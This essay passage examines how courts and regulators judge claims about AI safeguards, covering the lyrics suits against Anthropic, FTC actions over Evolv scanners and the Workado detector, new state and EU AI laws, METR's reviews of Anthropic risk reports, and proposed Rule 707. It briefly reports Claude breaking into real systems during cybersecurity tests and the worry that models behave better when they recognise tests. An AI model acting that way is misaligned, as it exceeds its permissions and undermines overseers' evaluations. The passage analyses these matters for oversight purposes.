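In October 2025 Lee denied Anthropic's motion to dismiss the publishers' claim that it was responsible for infringement by Claude's users. The publishers alleged that the guardrails detected when users asked for the publishers' lyrics and that Anthropic received a notice each time. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* quotes Lee's conclusion that, on these allegations, Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement." A judge has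 to assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the notices existed or what they contained.

This reasoning could discourage companies from measuring their own safeguards. A company that logs what its filter detects can study the filter's mistakes, but the log may also become evidence that the company knew about infringement. Judges could reduce the problem by separating requests that a filter stopped from lyrics that it let through, since a blocked request gives the user no copy. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had collected both prompts and infringing output, but Lee may never have to separate the two in this case. The publishers have dropped their claims about users' infringement, according to the summary of Anthropic's brief in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

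In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule for them without a trial on the remaining claim, that Anthropic itself infringed. They said their investigation had obtained verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs by asking Claude for them directly. If so, the guardrails of the time had serious gaps. But a song counts as soon as Claude produces its lyrics once, however many other requests it refused, so the count does not show an underblocking rate of 100%.

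Nobody in the case defends the output itself. The publishers quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content," and they say the company adopted its guardrails "after-the-fact." Anthropic responded in April that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. It also argued that the person who prompts Claude is the infringer, and that many of the publishers' examples came from the publishers' own agents. The point about agents is relevant to how often ordinary users obtained lyrics, but it is a weak answer to the charge that the safeguard failed, because someone has to ask for lyrics to test the guardrails.

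Lee held a daylong hearing on October 21, 2026, and appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defense. She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which Claude assembles from existing songs, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

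The parties would have to settle which outputs the guardrails should stop before anyone could calculate an error rate. A complete song, two quoted lines and a mash-up are different outputs, and a filter might catch nearly all complete songs but miss most mash-ups. If mash-ups are lawful, blocking them is an error.

The publishers have also filed a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs. A federal judge in California dismissed their claims on November 4 but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

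A suit by another music company, BMG, may soon produce a ruling about newer guardrails. On October 13 Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss BMG's claim about lyrics from any Claude model released after the first publishers' suit began in October 2023. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic's reasons are that BMG's six examples all date from the 2023 investigation and that BMG itself says later models have stronger guardrails.

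The first reason is somewhat persuasive, because BMG had three years to ask newer models for its songs, and a plaintiff with a fresh example would normally include it. The second is much weaker evidence, because BMG may have praised the later guardrails mainly to make the early ones look inadequate. Calling them "stronger" also doesn't establish how many lyrics still get through. If Lee relies on that statement, she will decide part of the case on an untested claim about a safeguard that both sides made because it suited them. BMG still has time to test the newer models before the hearing, which Lee has scheduled for February 24, 2027.

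## 2024 to 2026: what regulators ask developers to prove about safeguards

A company that tells American customers its product works must already have evidence for the claim. This duty, called substantiation, comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, reasons that an advertiser who states a fact also implies having a reasonable basis for it, so a company without one deceives its customers even if the claim later turns out to be true. In most of the lawsuits over filters and guardrails, by contrast, a claim that a safeguard worked could influence the result even if no one presented a test of it.

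### Weapon scanners in schools

On November 26, 2024, the FTC sued Evolv Technologies, which makes a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express, and asked the court to approve a settlement the two sides had already reached (FTC, *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). About 800 schools in 40 states used the scanners, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, and cut staffing costs by 70%. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing, and often flagged harmless items.

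Evolv insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector. In its complaint, which EFF quotes, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction," because the scanners detect only metal.

Buyers could have learned of the problems more than two years before the FTC sued. According to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*, the BBC reported in 2022 that Evolv's system could not consistently detect guns or bombs, and in 2024 that the company's claims of testing and approval by the British government were untrue.

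One missed knife is not enough to estimate how often such a scanner misses weapons, but false alarms alone could make it hard to use. Suppose 1,000 students walk through the scanner each morning, one entry in 10,000 involves a weapon, and the scanner catches 90% of weapons and stops 5% of everyone else. Guards would search about 50 students a day and find a weapon about once every 11 school days, after some 550 searches, so they might start searching less carefully.

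*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) described the first count as accusing Evolv of "false and unsubstantiated claims" about effectiveness. The FTC needs evidence of how the scanner performs to prove a claim false, but it can prove a claim unsubstantiated by showing only that Evolv lacked adequate evidence. Missing measurements therefore count against the company that made the claim, which is also best placed to supply them.

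In the settlement, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims about detecting weapons and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. FTC officials said that claims about technology "need to be backed up." The announced terms set no minimum detection rate, so Evolv could keep selling the scanners if it described them accurately.

### From 98% to 53%

Workado sold AI Content Detector, a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of text. The company advertised it as 98% accurate, and according to Federal Register (2025), the claim covered "all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the product "did no better than a coin toss." National Law Review reported that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

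The gap probably came from the choice of text. Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. Even a genuine score of 98% on academic abstracts could have misled a customer who wanted to check a blog post.

The 53% is also hard to interpret. Comparing it to a coin toss makes sense only if the score covers both human and AI text. Inside Global Tech (2025) describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text outside academic writing. If that is correct, the detector missed 47% of the AI text, and the figure doesn't measure how often it mistook human writing for AI text, which is the error that matters more to a student accused of cheating.

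The FTC announced a final order barring Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without "competent and reliable evidence." The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for such evidence was still developing but would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

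A duty to substantiate claims works best when the claim includes a specific number. A company that advertises "industry-leading safeguards" gives the FTC much less to check than one that advertises 98%, so the duty may encourage companies to make vague claims as well as to test their safeguards. It covers what a company tells customers, but generally not what its executives tell a legislative committee or its lawyers tell a judge.

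### What the new AI laws require

Several governments have passed laws specifically for developers of the most powerful AI models. These laws require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, even if they never advertise their safeguards.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it decides whether those measures are adequate. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

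California accepts a developer's own description of its safeguards if the description is honest. The developer chooses the tests and decides what counts as success. It must disclose whether outsiders took part, but it does not have to invite any. A developer could apparently comply by describing its classifiers in detail without ever calculating an underblocking rate.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reports can reveal that a safeguard failed in use, but only if the developer noticed the failure.

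Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who only compares a company's records with its framework could confirm that the company ran every test it promised without finding out whether the tests were any good.

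The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, adds evaluation by qualified outsiders. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself and to fine providers.

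Neither California's law nor the AI Act sets a maximum error rate for safeguards. That is defensible while there is no agreed way to measure one, but it leaves regulators to decide case by case what is adequate. Because these laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, they give companies little reason to report how many harmless requests their classifiers block.

### An outside review of Anthropic's claims

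Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, assesses the company's own models for several dangers, including misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It based this rating on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that its monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also listed reasons why it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and behave better during them.

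METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A low-risk rating based on limited capabilities can't support a claim about safeguards, and it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

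METR's reviewers could not confirm that Anthropic would notice if the risk were higher. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions but could not check that evidence against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review.

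METR assessed several of Anthropic's risk claims in 2026, with different access each time. The other reviews in the table are all by METR: *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a May review of the February report (2026), and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The last two concern the risk that AI could automate research and development.

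| Review | What METR had | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak |
| May, automated research | Non-public materials | Report did not adequately support its rating of very low risk |
| October, misalignment | Internal report only | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November, automated research | Private report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

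METR agreed with three of the four ratings but often doubted the arguments for them. A court or legislature that learned only that "an independent evaluator agreed" would miss most of what METR found. In March, METR also relied partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious failures, but it provides little evidence about failures that the company's monitoring would not catch.

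### Safeguards that were not running

A classifier that does well in tests gives no protection when it is switched off. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, and first released models with them in May 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes the company's disclosure that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no log that could reveal the failure.

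Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models, which left 62. This suggests that few contractors tried to misuse their access. But Sonnet 5 was itself acting as a safety classifier, so this count is hard to interpret without its underblocking rate, the share of harmful transcripts it missed.

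A second search that year shows why the rate matters. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of outside review helped expose the failure.

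Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four known cases is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones. If the four were a random sample, a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and they weren't random, since all four happened in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic could have measured the search better by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

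### What a claim about a safeguard should include

In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release and justify the overall conclusion. American judges listed overlapping considerations in a draft rule on AI evidence: whether anyone had validated a system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators had access to it and what records it kept (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

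Drawing on this guidance and the failures in earlier cases, a court or legislature could reasonably ask for seven things before relying on a safety classifier or refusal system:

- Test results for the product as users receive it, with the same model, classifiers and settings.
- The underblocking rate and the overblocking rate, each with its margin of error.
- The precision to expect in real traffic, given a realistic base rate.
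- The results of attacks by skilled testers who could change their approach after each refusal.
- Confirmation by an outside evaluator who could run tests of its own choosing, with a public account of what the developer withheld.
- A plan for finding failures after release, including a check that the safeguard is running everywhere it should be.
- An expiry date for the results.

Developers should report the overblocking rate for lawful requests that resemble dangerous ones, as well as the average over all harmless requests. A classifier for biological weapons might never block a question about cooking but block half the questions that vaccine researchers ask. The average would hide this, just as an average over all lawful uploads would hide that a copyright filter blocks every parody.

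Precision matters most when a flag has consequences beyond one refused answer. If most flags are wrong, a company should not close a customer's account because of a single flag.

Expiry dates matter because AI products change quickly. By the time Ahmed and colleagues published their study of how much of a book four models could reproduce, Anthropic had removed one of the four from its app. A sensible rule would make a result expire when the developer changes the model or the classifier in a way that could affect the result, and after perhaps six months even if the product stays the same, because attackers learn new methods.

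### How many tests are enough

A developer might report that testers sent 300 dangerous requests and the safeguard stopped them all. If the true underblocking rate is *p*, and each test is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate not ruled out, which is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

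| Tests with no failures | Highest underblocking rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A safeguard could pass 300 tests without a failure and still miss one dangerous request in 100. Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on the harm. It would be excellent for song lyrics, but might be far too high for instructions to make a pathogen, where a single complete answer could matter.

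The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often are not. If a tester writes ten requests and rewords each of them 30 times, the classifier may treat all 30 versions alike. In the worst case, the 300 tests provide only as much information as ten, and the underblocking rate could be as high as 26%. Developers should report how many distinct approaches their testers tried as well as how many prompts they sent.

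Even a large sample of independent tests provides little evidence of how a safeguard will perform against attackers who adapt. The formula gives the rate for requests like those in the test set, but an attacker looks for a request that works. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Once an attacker finds a reliable method, that attacker and anyone who reads about it may succeed on nearly every attempt.

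A percentage is therefore a poor summary of adversarial testing. A more useful summary would include how many skilled people tried, for how long and with what access, and whether anyone found a method that worked on many different requests. If 20 experts failed after 100 hours each, that would not prove a safeguard unbreakable, but it would give a legislator a rough idea of the effort needed to break it.

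### Secrecy, cost and delay

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret. An attacker could use a list of prompts that got past a classifier, and a competitor could learn from details of how a developer trains its models. Publishing a test set can also spoil it, as happened when filter companies corrected how they classified the sites on lists their critics had released. But a developer can publish error rates, sample sizes and a description of the testers without releasing any prompts, and can show the rest to an evaluator in confidence.

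Confidential review can also leave readers unable to check the reasoning behind a report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

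Outside evaluators may also depend heavily on the company they are evaluating. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR disclosed all of this and worked without pay, which supports its credibility. But when an evaluator reports having assessed a safeguard, a court should ask whether the evaluator tested it or only reviewed information about it.

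Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. Software can send 30,000 test prompts cheaply, but skilled human attackers are expensive, and someone has to judge the borderline answers. To spread the cost, a public institute could maintain a private test set and run it on many products, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology does for face analysis. Requirements could also depend on how the claim will be used, so that a company citing its classifier to win a lawsuit would have to prove more than a startup that only runs one.

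Testing also takes time, and an imperfect safeguard may prevent harm in the meantime. That is a good reason to let companies switch on a classifier before they have measured it perfectly, but it does not justify claiming that the classifier works. A developer can release it, say that its error rates are unknown, and publish them when they are ready. A legislature can likewise require a safeguard as an experiment and set a deadline for reporting the results. Retesting need not delay small updates by months, because developers can rerun automated tests within hours and save human testers for larger changes.

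### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Federal judges have considered stricter standards for AI output used as evidence. Rule 702, which requires expert opinions to be reliable, applies when an expert relies on an AI system but does not clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. Furman explains that a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition program might present its result while knowing nothing about how the program works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

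Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to the machine-generated output itself. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to another firm, Baker Botts. Some commenters thought the problem had not yet arisen, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

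On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft but did not advance it. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error." The committee's draft note adds that judges should usually exclude evidence from a system whose result nobody can explain, unless an expert can show, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. This is sensible for modern AI models, because their developers often can't explain a particular answer but can measure how often the answers are wrong.

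Rule 707 would help when a party offers a safeguard's output as evidence, such as a scanner's flag to show that an image depicts abuse or a text detector's score to show that a student cheated. It would help much less with claims that a safeguard works, such as the expert's description of Anthropic's filters in *Bartz*, which already fell under Rule 702. Like Rule 702, it would not apply to legislative hearings or appeals judges' own research.

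The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by the fall, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. If the committee revives the proposal, it will have to publish the revised text for comment again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.
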